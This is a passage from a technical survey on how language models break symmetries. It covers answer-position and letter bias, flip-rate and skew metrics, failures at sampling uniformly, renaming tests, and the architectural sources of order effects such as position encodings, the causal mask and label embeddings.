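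### Letters, positions and the answer key

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 50 four-option questions with 8 A's, 8 B's, 12 C's and 22 D's, at 84% accuracy. With only one ordering, a preference for D looks the same as a preference for the last position, so the system asked every question in three arrangements and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose to 92%, but 20 of the answers were still D. Only four answers were now wrong, so the key must have contained at least 16 D's. A balanced key would have 12 or 13, so the key explains part of the imbalance.

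Moving the correct option through every slot removes this problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this for 400 Ukrainian legal questions, showing three models the four options but hiding the question. If a model's choice doesn't depend on what the options say, its accuracy when the correct option is in slot j is the rate at which it picks slot j. The four rates add up to 1, so the four accuracies do too, even if the model strongly prefers some slots.

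For Amazon's Nova Pro the sum was 1.09, which is within sampling error of 1. It was 1.43 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 2.01 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so both could often identify the correct option without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 chose the four slots almost equally often. Sonnet 4.6 chose the last slot 45% of the time and the first 8%. Its accuracy was 65% when the correct option was last and 12% when it was first. Because the models had so little evidence, the rates at which they chose each slot are close to a prior over slots.

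But slot four was always D, so the letter and the position still moved together. To separate them, a tester has to cross the two, changing which letter stands on which line independently of which option stands there. With two options this takes four prompts. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France:

| First line, second line | Follows the content | Always picks A | Always picks the first line |
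|---|---|---|---|
| A. Paris, B. Rome | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| A. Rome, B. Paris | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| B. Paris, A. Rome | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| B. Rome, A. Paris | Paris | Paris | Rome |

An ordinary reordering test uses only the first two prompts, where the two habits produce the same answers. The habits produce different answers on the last two prompts. With four options, 16 prompts are enough to put every option on every line with every letter, by combining four rotations of the options with four rotations of the letters.

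Reordering the labels produces lists such as B, A or C, D, A, B, which are rare in ordinary text and which a model may handle oddly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* kept the labels in order and instead changed the set they came from, using Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and digits. Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot 9%, 10% and 9% of the time, respectively, and the last slot 42%, 48% and 31%. The paper concludes that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second". The results count against a preference for the token D, but they do not rule out a preference for the last label of a familiar series, because D, the Cyrillic Г and 4 each come fourth in theirs.

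Earlier evidence pointed the other way. Zheng and colleagues moved the letters across positions in 2024 and found that the letter mattered more than the position, as *GYROval* (2026) recounts. *GYROval* treats the size of the bias as well established and its direction as disputed. It also describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, who varied five features of a prompt, each with two options, and gave GPT-4 all 32 combinations. The model picked one slot up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 prompts removed the bias.

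Models may have preferences for both positions and letters. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt found in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the position of the winning option becomes readable from a model's internal state right after the last option, and that the model attaches a letter to it afterwards. A bias could enter at either step, and its source could differ between models.

### Flip rate and positional skew

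*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that a common bias score is exactly the product of how often a model changes its answer when the options move and how strongly those changes favour one letter. Very different models can therefore have the same score. Some change their answers often but lean only mildly towards one letter, while others rarely change an answer but nearly always end up on the same letter when they do.

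Each question is asked once for each rotation of its K options, so that each option appears once in each slot. The *flip rate*, FL, is the share of questions on which the model doesn't choose the same option every time. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions.

In this example, each new order moves the last option to the top and every other option down one slot. A model that always picks the same option therefore answers with each letter once.

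| Question | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Same option throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | Yes |
| 2 | C | D | A | B | Yes |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | No |
| 4 | A | B | A | A | No |

Two of the four questions flip, so FL = 1/2. Their eight answers consist of seven A's and one B, which gives shares g = (7/8, 1/8, 0, 0) and a skew of 0.364. All 16 answers together have shares f = (9/16, 3/16, 2/16, 2/16), with a standard deviation of 0.182, exactly half the skew. The reason is that a question with a stable answer contributes equally to every letter, so only the flipping questions can make the shares uneven:

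f − 1/K = FL · (g − 1/K), and therefore SD(f) = FL · SD(g)

A second model could reach the same 0.182 with all four questions flipping and half the skew.

The identity holds for any set of orders in which each option appears in each slot equally often. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) balances rubric scores in the same way when testing models that grade answers. Because rotation changes an option's letter and position together, the skew measures their combined effect.

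Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, and flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. The skew followed each model's general preference for certain letters, which the researchers estimated from a separate 5% of the questions. Dividing this preference out of the predictions reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. On questions with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 percentage points higher when the correct answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. About 15% of model pairs swapped ranks when the order of the options changed.

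The two factors can also respond differently to damage. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) stored the weights of two small Qwen3 models at lower precision. Their flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that give different choices, and their skew is the total variation distance from an even spread, which ranges from 0 to at most 1. The exact product therefore doesn't apply to their figures. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the smaller model's flip rate from 42% to 64% and its skew from 0.15 to 0.53. Adding random noise of the same strength to the weights instead gave flip rates of 58% and 66% in two separate draws, with skews of 0.15 and 0.37. The flip rate rose in every case, but the size of the skew depended on the particular damage.

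One of their questions was which item would be most useful at home during a power failure. At 16-bit precision, the model chose flashlights and batteries in all four forward orders. At 4-bit precision, it chose the option in slot A every time, which was flashlights and batteries in one order and hats, raincoats or insect spray in the other three.

### How much bias remains

Strong models now show little option bias on English questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each letter in turn on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst letter, and by 57 points when the prompt included five solved examples. The gap was 4 points for GPT-5.2 and 8 for DeepSeek-V4 without examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap to 5 points for Qwen3-1.7B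 and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4.

The results were less consistent in other languages. GPT-5.2 had a 21-point gap in Chinese even when asked to reason step by step, and Qwen3-30B had a 28-point gap in Japanese. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before answering are nearly immune, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias left to remove.

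Models that judge other models' answers have also improved. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds no position bias in any of the five 2026 language models it tested as judges, but does find it in eight typed decision models, tested as cheaper alternatives.

Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove every part of the bias. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested ten configurations of models that check answers about videos. The tendency to pick early options too often had a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, but this depended on one weak model, and the capable models showed no trend. Models at every level of ability avoided the last option.

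A small gap on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four commercial models on every ordering of questions from five MMLU subjects. Position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba interprets the lack of a signal there as a failure to measure bias rather than evidence that the models are unbiased.

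The upper limit follows largely from arithmetic. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so at accuracy A the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). At 95% accuracy, at most 20% of four-option questions can flip. Even if they all leaned the same way, SD(f) could not exceed 0.035, compared with 0.182 in the worked table. The lower limit is less general. Tamba attributes it to difficulty effects that hide subject-specific patterns, but a strong overall lean is easy to see at low accuracy. The 4-bit model that Khan and colleagues tested had its skew of 0.53 at 35% accuracy.

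Models can't use knowledge to answer meaningless questions, which leaves more room for the effect of labels to show. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 questions and their options from random words and marked one option of each as correct at random. Guessing would give a score of about 25%, but some models had median scores above 95%. In most runs, the correct answer had the same letter in the test question and all five solved examples, and the models copied the pattern.

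When a model predicts the letter repeated in its solved examples, that is good evidence of learning from the prompt but poor evidence of a lopsided prior. With four letters and λ = 4, Carnap's rule also predicts the repeated letter, giving it a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 4), or 67%, after five examples. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the answer in full, several models fell close to 25%. A prompt meant to measure a model's initial preference should contain no solved examples, or examples that use every letter equally.

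### Choices that should be even

Some prompts state that the options are interchangeable. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for uniformly random picks, 200 times for each type of request. It chose 42 in 78% of calls for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls for one from 1 to 10. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips. When the prompt barred 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of calls.

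Other models show similar biases. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never inspected A or D. An attacker who picks the least-inspected server would succeed 99.9% of the time against this model, compared with 75% if the model chose uniformly.

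Here too, a model may favour an option because of its name or its position in the list. When Gu and colleagues listed the choices as left, right, up, down, fire, the favourite was "up". When they changed the order to up, down, left, right, fire, the favourites were "left" and "right". The favoured words changed, but the third item was among the favourites in both lists.

Models that write multiple-choice questions tend to favour certain positions for the correct answer. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that Llama models tended to put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models underused D. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position, so labels can also weaken a position bias. Asking for a balanced answer key helped larger models and reasoning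 models most.

If a prompt gives no reason to favour any number from 1 to 100, a model should be as likely to reply "42" as "37". A model that picks 42 more often breaks this symmetry in its behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily have a skewed belief about random draws. If asked for the probability that a computer drew 42 uniformly from 1 to 100, it could correctly answer 1% and still reply "42" whenever it has to pick a number itself. The first question is about a hidden quantity, while the second asks the model to act. Language models also learn to predict text, and Gu and colleagues suspect that 7 and 42 are favourites because they are common in the training data. A model could accurately predict that the reply to such a request will be 42, even though a fair draw would rarely produce it.

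Jang and colleagues described distributions in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked GPT-4o for one sample per call. It answered A in all 200 calls, and switched to B when they exchanged the two probabilities. The model therefore passed the relabelling test on this target but did not sample from it correctly. When the labels have equal probability, however, any fixed preference for one of them breaks the symmetry. Across five targets, the total variation distance between the samples and the target averaged 0.52, compared with 0.03 when the model described the distribution in a single call.

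Describing a distribution that is already in the prompt requires little more than copying it. The survey test is more convincing because the prompt didn't contain the answer. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's direct estimate of how Americans had responded was 0.22 away from the actual survey results. When the model instead answered as 100 simulated respondents, the distance was 0.46.

Raising the temperature can't correct such picks. For some targets, the log odds between the two leading answers exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Temperature divides the log odds, so recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 14/log(7/3), or 17, but the maximum allowed was 2. The unevenness was much milder before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In three model families, the average distance from the target was about 0.2 for the original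 models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones.

This casts doubt on iterated in-context learning, a method for recovering priors from chains of answers, because the method assumes that each answer is a random sample from the model's posterior. If a tuned model nearly always gives its most likely answer, the chain reflects that tendency as well as the prior. A tester can check for this by repeating one round of the chain many times and comparing the spread of answers with the distribution the model describes.

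An even histogram isn't enough to show good sampling either. When Gu and colleagues included all earlier picks in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the digits from 0 to 9 about equally often but tended to avoid those it had just chosen, whereas independent draws would repeat the previous digit one time in ten.

### Exchanging the names of people

Exchanging "Smith" and "Jones" throughout a case file, with every other word fixed, also shows how strongly a model favours one of the names. Let L be the log odds of Smith's guilt against Jones's in the original file, and L′ the log odds of Smith against Jones after the exchange. Equivariance requires L′ = −L. Any pair of results divides into two parts:

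name effect = (L + L′)/2, evidence effect = (L − L′)/2

Suppose a model that must choose one culprit gives Smith 80% in the original file and 40% after the exchange. The odds for Smith are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3. The evidence effect is odds of √(4 × 3/2) = 2.45 to 1 in favour of whoever has Smith's role in the original file. The name effect multiplies the odds of guilt for whoever is called Smith by √(4 × 2/3) = 1.63. The model chooses the person in the same role both times, so a test that recorded only its verdicts would miss the name effect.

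Results from many pairs of names need both a signed average and a measure of spread, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Similarly, answers that flip can lean towards different letters on different questions and still leave the overall letter shares even.

If a language model rewrites a story for a new character, the wording changes along with the name, so a tester could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the name. Replacing only the name in a fixed text avoids this problem. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used both methods as a control in a study of misleading news feeds. Regenerating the narrative changed models' responses more than replacing the names did.

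If a test swaps "Mary" and "John" but leaves "she" and "he" in place, the new text is confusing, and a change in the model's answer may reflect that confusion. The pronouns therefore have to change with the names, but then the test measures the effect of name and gender together. Swapping two women's names avoids both problems.

### Renaming variables

Consistently renaming a variable in a computer program usually leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so programs offer a cleaner test than stories do. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a framework called Face/Off that replaces function and variable names with increasingly unhelpful ones: similar words, placeholders such as func0 and var1, or names from an unrelated program. An automatic check confirms that nothing else in the program has changed. Face/Off keeps names that refer to code outside the excerpt, since their meaning can't be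 determined from the excerpt alone.

The researchers tested mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, on matching programs to descriptions and on searching for, summarising and completing programs. Performance generally fell as names became less informative. Misleading names, which came from other programs, often made the output closer to what would fit those programs. Names had less effect when the models had to infer a variable's type and the surrounding code determined the answer.

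The loss from placeholders is weak evidence of a broken symmetry. Programmers choose names to describe what code does, so replacing a name like "sort_list" removes information about the function. With misleading names, the full program still determines what the code does, yet the outputs followed the names, which shows that the models gave the names too much weight relative to the code. Face/Off doesn't fully isolate the symmetry, however, because each condition also changes how much information the names provide. Exchanging var0 and var1 throughout a program would isolate it, since neither placeholder describes anything.

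Logicians call such a consistent renaming of interchangeable symbols an *alpha-renaming*. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, measure how well a model respects it with a score called *alpha-covariance*:

1. Write several versions of the same problem that differ only in the names of the interchangeable symbols. Let |P| be the number of versions.
2. Run the model on each version.
3. Undo the renaming in each output.
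4. Count the distinct outputs that remain, and call this number |U|.

The score is then

1 − (|U| − 1)/(|P| − 1)

The score is 1 if all the outputs agree after step 3, and 0 if they all differ. A score of 1 means the model was equivariant on the versions tested.

A model might be asked for values that make the formula "p and not q" true. The correct output makes p true and q false. If the available names are p, q and r, there are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to name the two symbols, so |P| = 6. One version is "r and not p", where the correct output makes r true and p false. If the model is right on five versions but makes both symbols true on the sixth, undoing the renamings leaves two distinct outputs, so |U| = 2 and the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

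The score would also be 0.8 if the model made that mistake on three of the six versions, because |U| counts distinct outputs, not how often each occurs. With 101 versions and two distinct outputs, the score would be 0.99, even if the versions were split almost equally between them. A score therefore means little without |P|, and it is useful to also report the share of versions that give the most common output.

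Alpha-covariance also doesn't measure correctness. A model that makes both symbols true in every version scores 1 and is always wrong. A formula such as "p or q" has several correct solutions, and a model that switches between them loses points without making a mistake. If the model samples its answers, running it repeatedly on one version shows how much they differ without any renaming.

Işık and Li also review earlier studies of names. In one, the choice of proper nouns affected accuracy on spatial reasoning. In another, models' performance on code fell by up to 70% after variable renaming and other changes that preserved the program's meaning, so the drop can't be attributed to names alone.

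### Substitution ciphers

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) extends renaming to ordinary words by replacing a share of the vocabulary in the texts given to language models. In the *reversible* version, each replaced word becomes the same other word every time, so "school" might become "apple" throughout the prompt. In the *irreversible* version, each occurrence gets a new random replacement, so "school" might become "apple" once and "river" the next time. Both versions replace the same words and look equally strange, but only the reversible one is a relabelling, because the irreversible one destroys information.

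Higher accuracy on the reversible version shows that the model uses the consistency of the substitution. The prompts contained 20 solved examples, chosen where possible to include replaced words from the test text. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the six models tested.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, irreversible | Llama 3.1 8B, reversible | Qwen2.5 7B, irreversible | Qwen2.5 7B, reversible |
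|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 58.3 | 63.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 64.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 29.7 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 53.7 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 62.5 |

For Llama on product reviews, the gap grew to 10 points with 50 examples. A larger Llama model was more accurate but had about the same gaps.

Fang and colleagues interpret the gaps as a measure of learning from the prompt rather than recalling a familiar task. But the models may not have deciphered the substituted words. If "today" replaces "love" throughout a set of reviews, a model can learn that "today" goes with positive reviews without connecting it to "love". This shortcut works well for judging reviews, but it would help much less with completing sentences, where Qwen had its largest gap. The researchers also looked for the original words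 in a model's internal states and found only weak signs of them.

The cipher test measures how well a model adapts when consistent evidence in the prompt contradicts the usual meanings of words. Equal accuracy on plain and ciphered text would not be a sensible goal. A model whose prior treated all words as interchangeable would achieve it, but that model would start with no knowledge of English and have only 20 reviews to learn from.

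### How these tests mislead

| Source of error | Possible wrong conclusion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The names carry real information | The model has an arbitrary preference | Exchange names that are equally uninformative, such as two invented words |
| The names differ in token count | The name itself changed the answer | Match names by number of tokens and by frequency |
| Accuracy is close to 100% | The model has no bias | Use harder questions, or hide the question |
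| Letters and positions move together | The model prefers a letter | Cross letters with lines |

Renaming a variable can change the number of tokens in a program, which is easy to overlook. A language model may read "x" as one token and a longer name as four. If the variable occurs ten times, renaming it pushes the end of the program back by 30 tokens. This change in position could alter the answer even if the model treated both names alike. A suitable comparison is to rename "x" to a meaningless name that is also four tokens long. Swapping two names already in the text keeps the total length the same if they occur equally often, although the words between them may still shift.

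Names that span several tokens also make the model's answer harder to read. Gu and colleagues note that the actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of the first token doesn't distinguish them. Comparing "Smith" with a three-token surname poses a similar problem, because the longer name's probability is a product of three factors. The tester has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each name, or give the people short codes and exchange the codes as well as the names.

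A rare name can lower accuracy regardless of its length, because language models tend to do better with common tokens. To control for this, Fang and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency on Wikipedia and replaced words only with others from the same group.

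## What in the architecture breaks a symmetry

The attention mechanism in a transformer is symmetric under reordering. In language models, position encodings and a causal mask break this symmetry. Symmetry under relabelling is lost because each token has its own learned *embedding*, the vector that represents it inside the network.

### Attention on its own

Tokens exchange information only through attention. A layer receives a vector xᵢ for each token and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

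yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) and sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

Here d is the length of the query vectors, and both sums run over all the tokens. The score sᵢⱼ depends on which tokens i and j are, not on their positions. Reordering the tokens therefore only changes the order in which the terms are added, so each token keeps the same output at its new position. This property is called equivariance. The other steps in a layer process each token separately, so a stack of layers is equivariant too. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves this by induction over the layers. The paper states the theorem for any transformer without a positional signal, but it fails for one with a causal mask, which removes some of the terms from the sums.

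Equivariance is a strong restriction. In an example from Bloem-Reddy and Teh, a linear layer that turns n numbers into n numbers normally has n² weights, but an equivariant one has only two, one for each item itself and one for the sum of all items. Attention is more flexible because its weights depend on the content of the tokens.

Attention also takes an average rather than a sum, so a model's prediction may not depend on how many coin tosses it has seen. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model without position encodings gives the same output at every position if all the tokens in a string are identical. Such a model would make the same prediction after a single 1 as after a hundred, whereas a Bayesian with a flat prior would raise the probability of another 1 from 2/3 to 101/102.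 A distinct start token solves the problem, because its share of the attention shrinks as the string grows.

Perfectly equivariant attention guarantees that a model passes the shuffling test, but not that it is exchangeable. The transformers in *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (Hassan, Loka and colleagues, 2025) read the observed data as a set. When such a model predicts several new values one after another, adding each to its input, their joint probability can still depend on the order of prediction. The researchers average over several orders to reduce this dependence.

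### Position encodings

An *absolute* encoding adds a vector pᵢ to whatever token stands at position i. If M combines the query and key matrices, the score (before scaling) becomes

(xᵢ + pᵢ)M(xⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = xᵢMxⱼᵀ + xᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMxⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ

Only the first of the four terms does not depend on position. The last involves only positions, so a layer can attend to, say, the previous position regardless of which token is there. The original transformer built pᵢ from sines and cosines of i at many frequencies, while some later models learn it.

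Most open language models now use *rotary* encodings, which split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on the two positions only through their difference. For example, if a query at position i and a key at position j are the same two-dimensional unit vector before rotation, and the angle is one radian per position, the score before scaling is cos(i − j). That is 1 for a token attending to itself, 0.54 for its neighbour and −0.42 two places away. Rotary encodings therefore preserve symmetry under shifts, since moving the whole text along by ten places leaves every score unchanged, but they break symmetry under reordering, since exchanging two tokens changes their distances to the others.

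Encodings make order effects possible without making them large, as the small coin-tossing networks in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* showed.

### The causal mask

With a causal mask, the sums for token i include only token i and the tokens before it. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains the consequence by comparing the inputs a, b, c and b, a, c in a network without position encodings. Suppose that a = 0, b = 6 and c = 12, and that every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Each layer then replaces every number with the average of itself and the numbers before it.

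| Input | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 1.5, 3 |
| b, a, c | 6, 3, 6 | 6, 4.5, 5 |

A language model predicts the next token from the last position. After one layer, that position holds 6 for both inputs. The two results would match even if attention were unequal, because c's query attends to the same keys and values in either order. A single layer therefore treats the tokens before c as a set. After two layers, the last position holds 3 for one input and 5 for the other. The results differ because the second layer averages the first layer's outputs, and the output at the first position depends on which token came first.

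A deep language model can therefore still use word order after its position encodings are deleted. Irie and others trained language models of up to 112 layers without encodings in 2019. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found such models competitive with standard ones and could read absolute positions from their internal states. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with rotary encodings for 14,000 steps and then without them for another 2,000. It ended up predicting text as well as a model that had kept its encodings for all 16,000 steps. A model that ignored the order of earlier words would be very unlikely to do this.

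The mask also gives some positions more weight than others. In the example, the final number after two layers gives a weight of 11/18 to the first token, 5/18 to the second and 2/18 to the third, because early tokens enter more of the averages. Real layers also add each token's input to its output (a residual connection). This changes the weights to 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least weight.

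*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the same U shape for deep networks and finds it before training. Ordinary training didn't remove this bias, although the paper doesn't claim that nothing can. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) separate the contributions of the mask, the residual connections and the encodings, and find that the three together often produce a U shape.

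Rotary encodings contain only relative positions, but the mask reveals absolute ones as well. If scores depend only on distance, so that sᵢⱼ = f(i − j), the attention weight (counting positions from 0) is

aᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / [exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))]

Under a causal mask, the softmax denominator for the token at position i has i + 1 terms, so it depends on the token's absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position helps to predict attention scores once the distance between tokens is known. Removing the mask from three pretrained models reduced this quantity by between 65% and 91%. The paper's layer-by-layer figures imply a smaller reduction in every layer than the overall figure for the same model. That is impossible if both cover the same heads and data,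 so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Turning off the rotary encodings made absolute position two to three times as visible, evidently because the rotations had been obscuring positional information already in the tokens' vectors. Some of this information comes from the first token. It can attend only to itself, so if every prompt begins with the same start token, its internal state is always the same and gives all later tokens a fixed reference point. After removing the mask from a Llama model, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token's embedding, which eliminated 40% of the remaining effect at the earliest positions.

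### When the evidence comes too late

The mask can also prevent a model from using evidence properly. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 language models on reading-comprehension questions, with the passage placed either before or after the question and its options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is close to the accuracy without any passage. When the passage comes last, the mask stops the option tokens from attending to it, so the model computes their representations without the evidence.

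Familiarity with passage-first prompts could also explain the gap. To test this, Ok and Lee compared nine models before and after instruction tuning and found nearly identical gaps. Adding five solved examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results count against instruction data as the cause, but both versions of a model share their pretraining text, in which passages may usually precede questions.

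The comparison with other architectures is suggestive. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which reads the prompt without a mask, and practically zero for BERT and its relatives, which have no mask at all. A model that guesses would also show no gap, so the BERT result means little unless those models score well above chance. Blocking attention from the options to the passage, while leaving the passage first, gives more direct evidence. This lowered accuracy to 42.5% with the same weights and text. That is below the accuracy with the passage last, so the intervention probably disrupted more than the one pathway.

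### Undoing a permutation

A model could become insensitive to order by first sorting its input into a standard order. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove that a simplified language model can't do this, even if the prompt states how the items were shuffled. Their model has a causal mask and any number of attention layers, but no other processing steps. The input is n rows that describe the permutation, followed by the n shuffled items. The model succeeds if the items appear in their original order in some n consecutive rows of its internal state. For any fixed weights and any permutation that moves something, some list of items makes it fail.

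The proof relies only on the mask. Suppose the original order is a, b, c and the shuffled order is b, a, c. Rows 1 to 3 describe the permutation, and rows 4 to 6 contain b, a and c. The latest block that could hold the sorted items is rows 4 to 6, so a would have to appear in row 4 or earlier. But a is first given in row 5, which row 4 can't attend to. Every permutation except the identity requires moving some item to an earlier place, so the same obstacle arises for all of them. Adding the usual processing steps between attention layers wouldn't help, since they work on one position at a time.

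Alur and colleagues give two ways around the result. The first is to remove the mask, and two layers are then enough. In a small experiment with ten items, a trained network with the mask had a squared error of about 2.5, no better than guessing, while one without it had an error of 0.00015. The second is to keep the mask and add n blank "scratch" tokens after the input. These tokens can attend to all the items, and two layers are again enough. The researchers conjecture that reasoning tokens may help language models partly by providing this kind of space, regardless of the tokens' content.

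The theorem doesn't rule out order-invariant predictions. Sorting is one way to get them, but the single masked layer in the three-token example ignores the order of the earlier tokens without sorting them. The theorem also requires the sorted items to fit within the input's rows, whereas a model that writes out an answer adds a position with every token.

### Separate embeddings

Relabelling fails for a different reason. A language model stores one row of weights for each token it can read and another for each token it can output. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) shows that renaming tokens leaves every probability unchanged if these rows are rearranged to match. Swapping A and B in a prompt does not rearrange the rows, so the probabilities can change.

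The log odds of answering A rather than B are

L = (w_A − w_B)·h

where w_A and w_B are the output rows and h is the internal state at the last position. After the swap, h becomes some other state h′, and equivariance requires (w_A − w_B)·h′ = −L. Nothing in the architecture enforces this.

Giving A and B identical rows would restore the symmetry, but the model could then not tell them apart. Such labels need to be distinguishable but still interchangeable. Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) point out in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* that ordinary language models have no such category of token, although Işık and Li have since proved that a specially designed transformer can have one. A tabular model with a separate encoding for each column has the same problem when someone rearranges the columns.

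Unlike the U-shaped position bias, a consistent preference for one label can't exist before training. Random initialization draws every token's row from the same distribution, so an untrained network that favors one label is as likely to favor A as B. If the two labels are interchangeable in the training data, standard training keeps the two preferences equally likely. A preference for A that recurs in every training run must therefore come from the data.

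### Lookup by order of mention

Suppose a prompt reads "Ruby eats the tuna. Simon eats the guava. What does Simon eat?" A model could locate the relevant fact by Simon's name or by its position as the second fact. Zhou's *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (October 2026) finds that language models represent the relevant fact by its position in the list.

Zhou recorded the internal state at the end of the prompt, after a middle or later layer, for the question about Ruby and the question about Simon, then took the vector difference between the two states. Exchanging the two sentences should leave this vector's direction unchanged if the model represents facts by name, and reverse it if the model represents them by order of mention. It reversed, with a cosine of −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B, where −1 is an exact reversal. Eleven other models also gave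 negative cosines, the weakest being −0.44.

Order of mention here means the order of the facts rather than the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In lists where people share a fact like this, the internal state was closer to the typical state for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

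Zhou also used the vectors to change the models' answers. On new lists of four facts, adding the vector that leads from one fact to another made Qwen answer with the target fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. In the earliest layers, the internal state mostly reflects the person asked about, so the model apparently uses the name to find the fact and then represents the fact by its place in the list.

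This mechanism doesn't necessarily make answers depend on order. The models correctly answered the two-fact questions used to compute the vectors, whichever fact came first. But order could affect answers in longer lists, where the states for later facts lie closer together and the first fact is the easiest to reach. Zhou suggests that this crowding may help explain why models retrieve information poorly from the middle of long texts.

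The architecture alone doesn't determine this method of lookup. In OLMo-2-7B, a model with published training checkpoints, exchanging the facts left the vector almost unchanged after 5 billion training tokens (a cosine of 0.98). By 42 billion tokens, the same exchange reversed the vector (−0.61). The model had switched from lookup by name to lookup by order of mention during training.

### Finding the cause

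A network with neither position encodings nor a mask is equivariant under reordering, whatever data it was trained on. Training data can therefore produce an order effect only through a component that makes the network sensitive to order. The practical question is whether different data would remove the effect while that component stays in place. Switching off part of a trained network disturbs the other parts that adapted to it, so retraining gives cleaner evidence where it is feasible.

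| Suspected component | Ablation | Result that implicates the component | Result that points to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encodings | Retrain without them, in a network that has no mask | The order effect vanishes | With the encodings kept, training on shuffled data nearly removes the effect |
| Causal mask | Retrain on the same data with attention in both directions | The effect shrinks sharply | The effect keeps its size and direction |
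| First token as a landmark | Replace its embedding | Position effects near the start shrink | They stay, and differ between models trained on different data |
| Separate label embeddings | Retrain from several random starts | The favourite label varies from run to run | The same label wins every time |
| The design as a whole | Test many untrained copies | The effect is already there on average | It appears or changes direction during training |

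## How training data preserves or breaks a symmetry

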